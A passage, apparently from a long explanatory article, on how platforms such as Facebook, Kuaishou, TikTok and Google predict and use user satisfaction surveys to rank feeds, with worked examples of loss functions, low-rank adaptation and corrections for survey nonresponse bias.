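The small, fixed pool of posts limits how far this result generalizes. The researchers chose the posts to contrast reliable news with unreliable news, fact-checks with conspiracy theories, and partisan pages with educational ones. Most real feeds also contain many posts about things like pets and birthdays, where clicks and considered judgments may agree. Everyone also worked with the same 15 posts, so one or two popular but bad posts could have pushed all 20 feeds away from the engagement feed, and a different set might have given a different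 result.

The engagement feed also reflected what other Facebook users had clicked on, so the difference between it and a participant's feed doesn't measure the gap between what that participant said and did. The coin task compares each person's words and actions, but the study excluded anyone who showed no gap, so a gap was certain to appear.

### Whether people choose their own side

The two studies differ on politics. In the Twitter study, ranking by stated preferences made timelines less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from people's political opponents. Hostility fell because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common. Milli and colleagues also found that people's feelings about their opponents after reading did not differ significantly between this timeline and the algorithm's.

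The feeds in the news-curation study leaned left, as the participants did, but they mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement feed did. Participants said they wanted a range of political views. The difference may come from the tasks. People designing a feed for a fictional user are saying what a good feed should contain. It is easy to favor diversity in general, and someone who sincerely does may well still reject a particular tweet that insults their party.

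People may also still favor their own political side after reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work by Agan and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. They suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas favoring one's own race or religion is more reflexive. If so, a platform that ranked by considered preferences could still produce one-sided political feeds.

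Milli and colleagues tried a version of the stated-preference ranking that broke ties in favor of tweets without hostility to the other side. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This small change could reorder many tweets because so many were tied. It also meant that the researchers' view of healthy debate decided the order of tweets that people had rated equally.

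### Misinformation in a live test

In 2020, Facebook tested using predictions of whether users would consider a post "worth your time" in its ranking of political content. It had already used predicted survey answers in ranking for years. The number of views of misinformation fell by 12 percent during the 15-day test, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Gizmodo's list of Facebook's internal documents includes a leaked announcement, probably about the same work, of an experiment to promote political posts that were worth users' time.

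The drop in misinformation was not inevitable, since readers who believe a false story may think it worth their time. The most likely explanation is that false political posts get more clicks and comments than their readers' opinion of them would justify. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar pattern in 2018, writing that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

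This test is a better guide to what a platform could achieve than either academic study, because Facebook used predicted answers and ranked the political posts available to each user. But 15 days is too short to show whether publishers would adapt. The summary by Cunningham and colleagues reports neither a margin of error nor the effect on time spent.

### Whether people give flattering answers

People may say they want calm, accurate posts because they think a decent person would. A feed ranked by such answers would suit the person they want to appear to be. Economists have often trusted behavior over stated preferences, partly because people adjust their answers to what they think the questioner wants to hear.

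The answers in the Twitter study don't seem to make participants look especially good, though. People trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to reject tweets from the other side while keeping the ones that attacked it. Some people also act on what they say they want even when it restricts them. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, for example, participants set binding limits on their own screen time.

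Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to avoid this problem, since participants were not describing their own habits. That probably helped, but participants may still have wanted to look like responsible designers in front of an interviewer. Using fictional users also made the results harder to interpret, because what someone thinks a young conservative ought to read may have little to do with what they want to read themselves.

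Better evidence comes from comparing what people say with several kinds of behavior. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their personal values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People's stated values correlated with those in posts from the accounts they followed, at an average of 0.30. They also correlated with the values in posts people liked and reposted, at averages between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the person's party, though these records covered only 149 people. But the correlation with the values that X's algorithm promoted was −0.15. The match with follows and likes suggests that people weren't merely claiming admirable values, but it doesn't rule that out, because reposts are public and can also be for show.

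Replies were the exception. Their correlation with stated values was close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this weighting leads the algorithm to promote values people don't hold, but they haven't tested this with an experiment. If they are right, X could bring its feed closer to people's stated values, without surveying anyone, by giving replies less weight.

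## Predicting survey answers for posts nobody was asked about

Platforms have far fewer answers than the researchers in the Twitter study, who had one for every tweet. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5 percent of video views and that viewers answer fewer than 2 percent of the questions, or fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would see about one question a day and answer at most one every seven weeks.

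Other platforms have the same problem. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, report a response rate of about 2 percent on a large platform they don't name (*Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, 2025). People open such an app to watch or read, and asking them about every item would disrupt that. Averaging the answers for each video wouldn't help much either, because a video with 10,000 views has about one answer and a new one has none.

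Platforms therefore train a survey-prediction model, like the one that estimated how Dana would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues said they already used surveys this way. Instagram predicts whether people will find a short video entertaining or funny. Cristos Goodrow wrote in 2021 that YouTube had trained a deep neural network "to predict potential survey responses for everyone".

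### Learning from the answers that exist

To train such a model, a platform takes the views that did get an answer and turns each answer into a number s, usually 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. The model calculates a probability p from what the platform knows about the viewer and the post. The usual penalty for a wrong guess is the cross-entropy loss:

Loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

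If p is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the viewer is satisfied and 1.61 when the viewer is dissatisfied. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. Suppose 80 of 100 similar viewers were satisfied. Predicting 0.8 for all of them gives an average loss of 0.50, while an overconfident 0.95 gives 0.64. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the prediction toward the true proportion, and the platform can use it as a probability in the value function, as it did with Dana's three videos.

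Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAQRec* that the average loss would ideally cover every view. But a platform can calculate the loss only for views with an answer, and people who answer may differ from people who don't. *SAQRec* and the method from Yu and colleagues at TikTok therefore give more weight to answers that were unlikely to be given.

Most answers are also favorable, so a poorly designed model may predict that everyone will be satisfied with everything. To prevent this, Christakopoulou and colleagues counted each rating of one to three stars three or five times as heavily as a rating of four or five. This weighting would have made the model overestimate how often people were dissatisfied, so they then scaled its predictions back to match the real proportions.

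They also found that knowing which item the person had seen predicted the survey answer better than knowing how many seconds they had spent on it. Adding the creator, the time spent and the person's history improved the predictions further. In more than two million interactions with survey answers, people who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who finished the same share of an item often rated it very differently.

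### Using "See less often" as an anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate what people valued on Twitter without a survey. They studied notifications, such as an alert that several accounts had liked a tweet, which users could dismiss by clicking "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody clicks this on a notification they value. They called the click an anchor because they fixed its meaning in advance and used it to infer what the other behaviors meant.

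Some invented numbers show how this is possible. Suppose people click "See less often" on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If the click occurs on 0.7 percent of the notifications that people opened, then 0.7 ÷ 2, or 35 percent, of the opened notifications were unwanted, and people valued the other 65 percent. If it occurs on only 0.1 percent of those they retweeted, people valued 95 percent of them. In general:

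P(not valued | behavior) = P(see less often | behavior) ÷ P(see less often | not valued)

This calculation gives an estimate for every notification with the same behavior, including the great majority that did not get the click.

The calculation goes wrong if the behavior itself changes how likely people are to click "See less often". On Twitter, people often opened a notification to find out what it was before clicking "See less often". Suppose they click it on 2 percent of the unwanted notifications they have opened, but on only 1 percent of unwanted notifications overall. If they click it on 0.7 percent of all opened notifications, dividing by 1 instead of 2 would suggest that 70 percent of opened notifications were unwanted, when the correct figure is 35 percent.

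The researchers ran into this problem with real data. When their model ignored the link between opening and dismissing, it estimated a 0.32 chance that someone valued a notification they had clicked on, lower than the 0.5 they had assumed for notifications in general. Adding the link raised the estimate to 0.65. In the corrected model, which they fitted to three days of data from millions of users, the estimate was 0.77 for watching a video, 0.93 for replying and 0.95 for lingering for more than 12 seconds.

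The model also learned combinations that a weighted sum of behaviors would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.91) if the person had opened the app from the notification on their phone's home screen, but much weaker evidence (0.64) if they were already in the app when they clicked, since they might have stayed anyway.

These numbers depend on the bold assumption that people valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm chose and none of those sent at random. The researchers used the difference between the two sets to estimate how often people open things they value. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. The order of the behaviors is therefore more believable than the exact probabilities.

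Even the order is open to doubt for replies, which Epstein and colleagues found to be almost unrelated to people's stated values on X. Someone who spends an evening arguing with a stranger may wish they hadn't and still never click "See less often", so the anchor would count the argument as valued. Milli, Belli and Hardt recommended comparing the estimates with survey answers, which could have revealed this, but they didn't do it.

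### Meta's layer on top of existing predictions

Meta uses survey answers in its User True Interest Survey model for Facebook Reels. It asks randomly chosen viewers its interest question every day and collects thousands of answers. These are too few to train a large ranking model from scratch, so Meta trains a small additional layer that takes the main model's predictions as inputs and estimates the chance that the viewer would call the video a match. The layer also uses new features describing the viewer's behavior, the video and signs of interest.

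Dana had a 0.80 chance of watching the street fight video to the end but only a 0.05 chance of liking it. A survey-trained layer could learn that people tend to rate videos with this combination poorly. The original value function couldn't, because it added four points for every unit of predicted watching, whatever the other predictions were. But if the layer's inputs, which are the main model's predictions and the videos' other features, are the same for two videos, it will predict the same answer for both, even if Dana would love one and resent the other.

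Meta uses the survey model's predictions in both ranking and retrieval. In the final ranking stage, they are one more term in the value function. Earlier, when the system gathers candidate videos, they help update each person's interest profile so that the system fetches different videos. Meta also trains some of its retrieval models to reproduce the predictions. Their use in retrieval may matter more than the extra ranking term, because the value function can only promote videos that the system has fetched.

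Meta tested the predictions by comparing them with survey answers and with the simpler rules it had used before. Precision is the share of videos the system identified as matches that viewers also called matches. Recall is the share of real matches that the system found, and accuracy is the share of all videos it classified correctly.

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
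| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Social Media Today reported an improvement from 48.3 percent to more than 70 percent, but that compares the old precision with the new accuracy.

The three measures are consistent only if about 39 percent of the videos in the test were matches, or about 393 in every 1,000. Per 1,000 videos, the old rules would have found 178 of those matches and wrongly picked out 191 other videos, while the survey model would have found 260 and wrongly picked out 151. A system that always answered "no match" would have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model's 71.5 percent accuracy is a real improvement on that, but the old rules were easy to beat. The comparison also can't show how much survey answers add to a well-trained engagement model.

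Meta then ran an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. Violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34 percent. Meta also reports better retention, but gives no figure for it and no margins of error for the other results.

These are large gains for a mature product. The survey question probably explains part of them, because people can be expected to watch and share more when videos match their interests. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a survey term would handle videos that people can't stop watching but don't value, which it would have to rank lower despite high engagement. Meta lists several unsolved problems, including predictions for people with little history and bias in who receives the survey. Bakhshi and colleagues built a similar model for the question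 about returning for similar posts and added it to the final ranking stage.

### Predicted answers as training targets

Adding a survey term to the value function leaves the rest of the ranking system trained on behavior. Some companies also use predicted survey answers to train the system that selects the posts.

Christakopoulou and colleagues used predicted satisfaction to train a system that gathers candidates before the final ranking. The system learns by reinforcement, meaning it receives a numerical reward for each recommendation and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The reward had depended only on engagement, and the researchers multiplied it by the predicted probability that the person was satisfied.

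Suppose someone spends ten minutes on a video with a predicted satisfaction of 0.7, and four minutes on another with 0.9. Multiplying time by predicted satisfaction gives rewards of 7 and 3.6, so the longer view still gets the higher reward. When the researchers tried this, it reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. They got better results by setting the reward to zero whenever predicted satisfaction was 0.75 or lower. In the example, this cuts the ten-minute view's reward to zero and leaves the four-minute view's at 3.6. An ordinary weighted sum has no such cutoff, so enough watch time can always make up for low predicted satisfaction.

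In a live test lasting over a month, five-star answers rose 0.48 percent, and one- and two-star answers fell 1.89 percent. Dismissals fell 3.03 percent, though the researchers had not trained the satisfaction model on them. Because survey answers were scarce, the main measure of success combined engagement with predictions from a different satisfaction model. On that measure, satisfying engagement rose 0.23 percent and unsatisfying engagement fell 0.93 percent.

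Using a separate model to evaluate the recommender makes it less likely that the recommender was just exploiting its own errors, but doesn't rule this out. The researchers found that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better live than predicting the star rating. They suspect this was partly because the evaluation model had also learned to predict "satisfied or not", so some of the measured gain may come from the similarity of the two models. The real survey answers, which are better evidence, moved in the same direction.

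SAQRec, which Kuaishou tested on its app, also starts with a separate satisfaction model. That model estimates a survey answer for every past view, and the recommender learns to predict both clicks and these estimates. The recommender also groups the videos a person has clicked on by estimated satisfaction, so it can treat clicks on disappointing videos differently from clicks on good ones. Later in training, the recommender mixes its own predictions into the estimates it learns from. This may correct some early mistakes, but it also moves the training targets further from viewers' actual answers.

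Zhang and colleagues tested SAQRec on 9,756 users of a short-video platform who had answered surveys. The system had to pick, from 100 videos, the one each person clicked on next. It put the right video first 36.4 percent of the time, compared with 33.7 percent for the best competing system. Without the estimated answers as training targets, the figure fell to 35.7 percent.

Predicting clicks is an odd test for a system designed around the fact that people click on videos they don't like. The test shows that survey answers help predict clicks, but a feed could get better at predicting clicks while showing people more videos they regret watching. In a seven-day live test, SAQRec increased watch time and, more relevantly, the ratio of positive to negative feedback.

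### Kuaishou's EASQ

Li and colleagues argue that SAQRec can't keep adjusting to new survey answers as they arrive, because its satisfaction model is trained separately and then added to the ranking system. Their system, EASQ, updates the ranking model continuously with both behavior and survey answers. But records of behavior outnumber answers by thousands to one, so in ordinary training the answers would barely affect the model. If engineers gave the answers enough weight to matter, a few responses could destabilize the model.

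EASQ gets around this by storing what it learns from surveys in a separate, much smaller set of numbers. A layer of the main model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W₀. EASQ adds a parallel route through two narrow matrices, A and B:

h = W₀x and h′ = BAx

If W₀ had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million adjustable numbers, whereas A with 8 rows and B with 8 columns would contain 16,000 in total. Engineers use this technique, called low-rank adaptation, to adjust large language models with fewer computing resources.

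The model then uses the sum h + h′ to predict both behavior and satisfaction. During training, errors in predicting behavior change only W₀ within this layer, and errors in predicting satisfaction change only A and B. Engineers call this blocking gradients, because a gradient is the calculation of how each number should change to reduce an error. The model can therefore use what it has learned from surveys to predict behavior, without letting behavior data overwrite it. Above this layer, each prediction has its own group of small networks, called experts, and the model varies how much each expert contributes from case to case.

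This arrangement gives the main model access to survey information but doesn't make it rank by that information. For that, EASQ uses a third loss, adapted from a method for training language models called direct preference optimization. It applies to pairs of videos, one that got "Satisfied" and one that got "Dissatisfied":

Loss = −log σ(β[log(y₊/r₊) − log(y₋/r₋)])

Here y₊ and y₋ are the main model's scores for the satisfying and dissatisfying videos, and r₊ and r₋ are the scores from the part of the model that predicts survey answers. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is fixed at 0.1. Rearranging the part in square brackets makes it easier to see what the loss rewards:

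log(y₊/y₋) − log(r₊/r₋)

The loss falls as the main model favors the satisfying video more strongly than the survey part does. Suppose the survey part scores the satisfying video four times as high as the other. The table shows the effect of changing the main model's ratio. The last column gives the strength of the push toward a higher ratio, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Main model's ratio (y₊/y₋) | Loss | Strength of push |
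|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The loss keeps falling after the main model matches the survey part's ratio of 4, and the push to widen the gap is still almost as strong there as when the main model had the two videos in the wrong order. With β as low as 0.1, the survey part's scores hardly affect the result. In practice, the loss works much like one that simply trains the main model to score satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones by as wide a margin as possible.

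In language models, the comparison scores come from a frozen earlier version of the same model and keep the new version from drifting too far from it. In EASQ, they come from a network trained only on survey answers, so they can't limit drift in this way. The main model's other task, predicting behavior, limits it instead. Li and colleagues found that giving the preference loss more weight improved ranking quality up to a point, then made it worse.

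EASQ ranks videos by the main model's score alone, with no separate term for predicted satisfaction. In Dana's feed, one could raise the survey weight from 1 to 4 and see which video moved up. EASQ spreads the influence of survey answers through the model, which makes it harder for anyone, including Kuaishou, to tell how much those answers affect the ranking.

Li and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered. Results for both behavior and satisfaction worsened most without the low-rank route. They also worsened without the preference loss and when a single network replaced the group of experts. The complete system ranked surveyed videos better than SAQRec, by about 3 percent on average across several measures. Ranking surveyed videos is a more relevant test than predicting clicks, though Li and colleagues had rebuilt SAQRec on their own ranking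 framework for the comparison.

They then tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app, using about 5 percent of the main traffic. The control group had Kuaishou's existing ranking model.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Comments | +0.18% | +0.98% |
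| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Real survey answers, the most important outcome, improved slightly in both places. About 71 percent of answers in the survey data used by Zhang and colleagues were positive, so a 0.93 percent rise from that level would add about two-thirds of a percentage point.

Forwarding rose more than satisfaction did, as one might expect if answers given mid-video resemble likes and shares. Meta and both Kuaishou teams report that engagement rose along with survey results. The two may usually rise together, but companies also have little reason to launch, or write about, a change that satisfied people but reduced watch time.

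### How accurate the predictions are

One platform at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey-prediction models typically reach a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, although some models do better. If predictions and opinions both follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.2 correctly picks the better-liked of two random posts about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

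Such a weak prediction can still improve a feed, because a ranking system chooses from so many posts. Suppose it picks the 10 posts with the highest predictions out of 500. Under the same assumption, the viewer would on average rate these about half a standard deviation above the typical candidate, or higher than roughly two-thirds of the 500. The feed would be noticeably better, even though the model would be wrong about many individual posts. This is an upper estimate, because a real value function contains many other terms and the model may do worse on candidates unlike the posts it learned from, most of which an engagement-driven system had selected.

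Some of the error also comes from the answers themselves. The same viewer might give a video four stars today and three tomorrow, which limits how well any model can predict the rating. The model's correlation with the viewer's more stable opinion may therefore be somewhat higher than 0.2. But that figure could overstate how useful the model is for ranking videos for a single viewer, if the model is best at predicting which viewers tend to give high ratings. Knowing that Dana is a generous rater doesn't help to choose among her three videos.

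An average correlation can hide large differences in how well a model predicts answers. Several platforms at the workshop had found that accuracy varied by topic, such as between cats and politics, and by user. They suggested collecting more answers where the model does badly. That would help with topics, since a platform can show more surveys on political posts, but it is harder to do for people who rarely open the app, because they see few posts. Zhang and colleagues found that SAQRec brought smaller gains for the least active users, whose short histories gave it little data.

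The effect of poor predictions is easy to miss. A well-calibrated model that can't predict which political posts someone would value will score them all close to the average. If it gave each of Dana's videos 0.5, the survey term would add two points to all three and leave the street fight on top. The platform would be using survey predictions everywhere, but engagement would still determine the order where those predictions were least informative.

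Some questions may have more predictable answers than others. In 2019 Facebook trained a model on survey answers about whether a comment was high or low quality, and its internal documents describe models based on these surveys as performing well in languages other than English. People probably agree more about whether a comment is abusive or thoughtful than about whether a video was worth their time. If so, a model can predict ratings of comment quality well with little information about the individual reader.

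### Predictions by language models

Language models can read a post and the history around it, which might help where survey answers are scarce. The clearest recent test comes from web search. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) predicted how people would rate the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. They used a pop-up question on a commercial search engine to collect 6,589 ratings on a five-point scale, and set aside about a fifth for testing.

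Behavior is hard to interpret in this setting. Someone who reads the summary and then spends a minute on a website may have found the summary inadequate, or it may have made them curious about something else. The researchers had a language model use the search, the summary and the page the person visited to classify each action as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. The model then predicted the overall rating. They trained it with rewards for predicting ratings close to the real ones, and for classifying the most important actions the same way as a more capable model whose own predictions had been right.

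The predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real ratings, but were wrong by more than one point on average. The best conventional models, which used behavior and a quality score for the summary, reached about 0.41. Language models that saw only the search and the summary, with no behavior and no special training, reached between 0.34 and 0.37. Reading the text was thus less useful than knowing what the person did, and combining the two worked best.

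These correlations are well above 0.2, but they don't show that language models would do as well in feeds. People usually search because they want to know something, so it is fairly clear what counts as a helpful summary, but less clear what would make a puppy video satisfactory. The method also relies on what the person did after seeing the summary, whereas a feed has to rank posts before anyone has reacted to them. Its most plausible use in a feed would be to estimate survey answers for posts people have already seen. A faster model could then learn from those estimates, as SAQRec does.

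Some researchers use language models to simulate users instead. *Beyond Action Imitation* (2026) describes a simulated user for online advertising that chooses an action, rates its satisfaction from 1 to 4 and gives a reason. The instructions require the rating to fit the action, so a click should normally get at least a 3 and negative feedback a 1, with an explanation for any exception. This makes the simulated users more coherent, but real people are often dissatisfied with what they click on.

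## Who answers the surveys and how nonresponse is corrected

A survey-prediction model learns only from people who answer, and they may differ from everyone else in what the survey measures. Statisticians call the resulting error nonresponse bias. Nonresponse is the last of four filters, because a platform gets an answer only if the person still uses the app, the ranking system showed them the post, something triggered the question, and they chose to reply.

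### Four filters

A survey inside an app can't reach people who have stopped using it. Yu and colleagues warn that inappropriate videos may drive people away from TikTok, in which case the survey would miss those with the most to complain about. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 400 aren't. If 100 of the dissatisfied users quit, satisfaction among the rest rises from 60 to 67 percent, although nobody's feed has improved. Heavy users can also dominate the answers. A platform that picks views at random will survey someone who watches 200 videos a day ten times as often as someone who watches 20. TikTok limits this by showing each person only one survey within a short period, and Bakhshi and colleagues sampled active and less active users separately.

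People can also rate only posts the ranking system showed them. If it never shows Dana a documentary about fungi, the platform can't learn from surveys that she would have loved it. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Marlin and colleagues compared ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had picked for themselves, and found strong evidence of selection bias. A platform could run a similar check by putting a few random posts in people's feeds and asking about them, though many of those posts would be dull.

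The rule for triggering a survey affects measured satisfaction because people skip so many videos. Kuaishou's threshold of seven seconds or half the video excludes quick skips, whereas the Meta survey by Bakhshi and colleagues included them. Suppose people swipe away 40 of 100 videos within two seconds and would call 10 percent of those satisfying. They watch the other 60 past Kuaishou's threshold and would call 70 percent of those satisfying. Measured satisfaction would be 70 percent under Kuaishou's rule and 46 percent under Meta's. The 70 percent figure is correct for the videos people stayed with, but a ranking system has to score videos before anyone knows which ones people will skip.

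Most people who see a survey question ignore it. The platform knows whom it asked, so it can compare those who replied with those who didn't and try to correct for the difference.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The usual correction weights each answer by the inverse of the person's estimated chance of responding, called the propensity. If a platform shows 10,000 questions, half to people who often reply and half to people who seldom do, each answer from the second group gets more weight.

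| | Often reply | Seldom reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions shown | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly satisfied | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 120 | 20 | 140 |
| Weight of each answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

Of the 200 raw answers, 140 are satisfied, or 70 percent. That is too high because three-quarters of the answers came from the more satisfied group. Weighting makes each answer from the first group represent about 33 questions and each answer from the second represent 100. The weighted estimate is 6,000 out of 10,000, which matches the true 60 percent.

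In general, if N is the number of questions shown, s is 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for a dissatisfied one, and π is the chance of a reply:

Estimated satisfaction = (1/N) × the sum of s/π over all answers

If a person replies to a question with probability π, an answer with value s adds s/π to the sum, and a nonresponse adds nothing. On average, the question therefore adds π × s/π = s, just as if everyone had replied. To train a survey-prediction model, a platform likewise multiplies the loss for each answer by 1/π.

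The method fails when π is zero, because there are no answers to weight. It therefore can't correct for Kuaishou's trigger, under which a video skipped after two seconds has no chance of getting an answer.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, 50 answers carry half of the total weight, so the 200 weighted answers are about as informative as 150 equally weighted ones. A careless tap by someone who seldom replies also counts three times as much as one by someone who replies often.

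### When satisfaction itself affects who replies

In the example, satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group were equally likely to reply. Now suppose that all 10,000 questions go to people the platform can't tell apart. Half are satisfied, and 3 percent of them reply. The other half are dissatisfied, and 1 percent of them reply. The platform gets 150 satisfied answers and 50 dissatisfied ones, so it estimates satisfaction at 75 percent when the true figure is 50 percent.

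Weighting by group leaves the estimate at 75 percent, because there is only one group and its 2 percent response rate gives every answer a weight of 50. Weights of 33.3 for satisfied respondents and 100 for dissatisfied ones would give the right result, but to calculate them the platform would need to know how many of the people who ignored the survey were satisfied. The platform can't work this out from the answers, because the same 200 would have arrived if 75 percent of people really were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to reply.

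Statisticians say that answers are "missing at random" if replying is unrelated to the opinion among people with the same recorded characteristics, and "missing not at random" if it is still related. Bailey (2025), in *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, uses a formula by Meng to show how much damage a weak relationship can do:

Error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

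Here ρ is the correlation between replying and being satisfied, n is the number of answers and σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction. In the uniform group, the square root is 7 and σ is 0.5, so a correlation of about 0.07 is enough to cause the 25-point error. Surveying a hundred times as many people at the same response rates would leave the error unchanged and make the wrong figure look more precise.

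### Google's 2020 study

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google applied inverse propensity weighting to satisfaction surveys in a recommender system. Economists and survey researchers had long used the method, but the Google researchers believed they were the first to use it for this purpose. Their platform asked people to rate an item from their recent history, and about 2 percent responded.

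Response rates rose with satisfaction scores. People who ignore a survey leave no score, so this comparison presumably used averages for groups of users or items. If so, it shows that groups with higher response rates were more satisfied, and weighting can correct for that. It doesn't show whether satisfied people were more likely to reply than others in their group, a bias that would remain after weighting. The researchers also write that people tend to respond only when they feel strongly. That would bring in both angry and delighted answers, but most of the answers they received were favorable.

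They built a neural network with two outputs, or heads. Both use the same numerical descriptions of the user, the item and the context, such as the user's favorite topics, the item's popularity and the time of day. One head learns from every survey shown and predicts the probability that the user will respond. The other learns from the answers and predicts satisfaction, with each answer weighted by the inverse of that probability. They train both heads at once.

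The response head was hard to train because people ignored 49 surveys for every one they answered. The researchers randomly discarded ignored surveys until there were as many answered as ignored, then rescaled the predictions to match the real response rate. With this change, the head trained faster and became more accurate.

They also limited the weights, because a few very large ones can make training unstable. The largest allowed weight was the inverse of the 25th percentile of predicted response rates, and the smallest was the inverse of the 75th. If those percentiles were 1 and 3 percent, every weight would lie between 33 and 100. Someone with a 0.2 percent chance of replying should have a weight of 500 but would get 100. The limit weakens the correction for the people least likely to reply, and the researchers accepted some remaining bias to keep training stable. Instability and remaining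 bias are both common problems in recommender research. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes finding suitable propensities as still a major challenge.

On existing data, weighting reduced prediction errors for people unlikely to respond without increasing them for people likely to respond. But the researchers could measure errors only on answered surveys, so this test couldn't detect the kind of bias in the uniform group.

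A live test compared ranking with the weighted model to ranking with an unweighted one. It split users into random buckets and sorted the buckets by response rate, from under 0.84 percent in the lowest group to between 2.6 and 4.8 percent in the highest. With the weighted model, unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall, and most where response rates were lowest. It rose slightly in the buckets with the highest rates, as one might expect from a model that gives frequent responders less weight.

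The overall drop is better evidence than the pattern across buckets. Buckets filled at random differ in response rate only by chance, so a low rate in one bucket is weak evidence that the people in it are less willing to answer. The paper doesn't explain how unsatisfying engagement was measured. If the measure came from survey answers, it also leaves out the people who never reply.

### TikTok's survey model

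TikTok used the same kind of weighting in a model that mainly predicts bad experiences. The model has a separate output for each complaint, such as "I don't like it" or sexually suggestive content. TikTok adds each prediction as a term in its value function.

A second model, which Yu and colleagues call the survey-submit model, predicts how likely someone who sees a survey is to submit an answer. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Each answer then counts in inverse proportion to that likelihood.

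The paper's explanation of the method starts from a formula that it presents as the chance that a viewer likes a video:

P(like | survey shown) = P(like | answered) × P(answered | survey shown)

The right-hand side is actually the chance that a survey produces a submitted "like". If 2 percent of people answer and 75 percent of them choose "like", it comes to 1.5 percent, which nobody would take for the share of viewers who liked the video. The formula leaves out everyone who liked the video and ignored the survey. The full version is:

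P(like) = P(like | answered) × P(answered) + P(like | not answered) × P(not answered)

In the uniform group, this is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.495 × 0.98, or 50 percent. The platform can't observe the 0.495. If everyone were equally likely to answer, the average of the paper's formula would equal the share of likes among submitted answers multiplied by the response rate. The paper says it would equal the share itself, which is 50 times larger in this example. The mistake doesn't affect the system, because TikTok uses the standard weights.

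The table shows how well the model distinguished complaints from other answers, before and after weighting. Each figure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen complaint higher than a randomly chosen non-complaint, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns cover the quarter of cases in which people were least likely to submit an answer.

| Complaint | All, before | All, after | Least likely to submit, before | Least likely to submit, after |
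|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't like it" | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.710 | 0.855 |
| Sexual content | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.867 |
| Inappropriate | 0.785 | 0.796 | 0.672 | 0.697 |

Two of the three predictions improved greatly for reluctant responders, but those figures may be based on very few cases because this group submits few surveys and complaints are rare. Even after weighting, the model's average prediction of sexual-content complaints in this group was 46 percent below the real rate.

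In live tests, the share of survey answers that reported sexual content fell by 1.44 percent, and the share that called a video inappropriate fell by 3.53 percent. TikTok then recalculated the first result, weighting each of the test's survey answers by the inverse of its predicted chance of being submitted, and the drop grew to 3.9 percent. The larger drop, which Yu and colleagues treat as validation, is weak support because the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for both training and evaluation, so an error in it would affect both.

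Fewer than one in 10,000 TikTok views came with a survey answer, so TikTok also wanted to learn from the rest. It trained a "teacher" model that used what people did after a video appeared, including likes, dislikes and reports. The teacher estimated a survey answer for each view without one. TikTok then discarded the estimates in an uncertain middle range and trained a "student" model on the remaining estimates and the real answers. Like any ranking model, the student has to make its predictions before people react to the video.

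Yu and colleagues present this as a remedy for exposure bias. It helps with videos that people saw without a survey, but it provides no information about videos that TikTok never showed them. Any bias in the answers that trained the teacher also affects the estimates, so TikTok tried combining the two methods. The combination worked better than the teacher alone.

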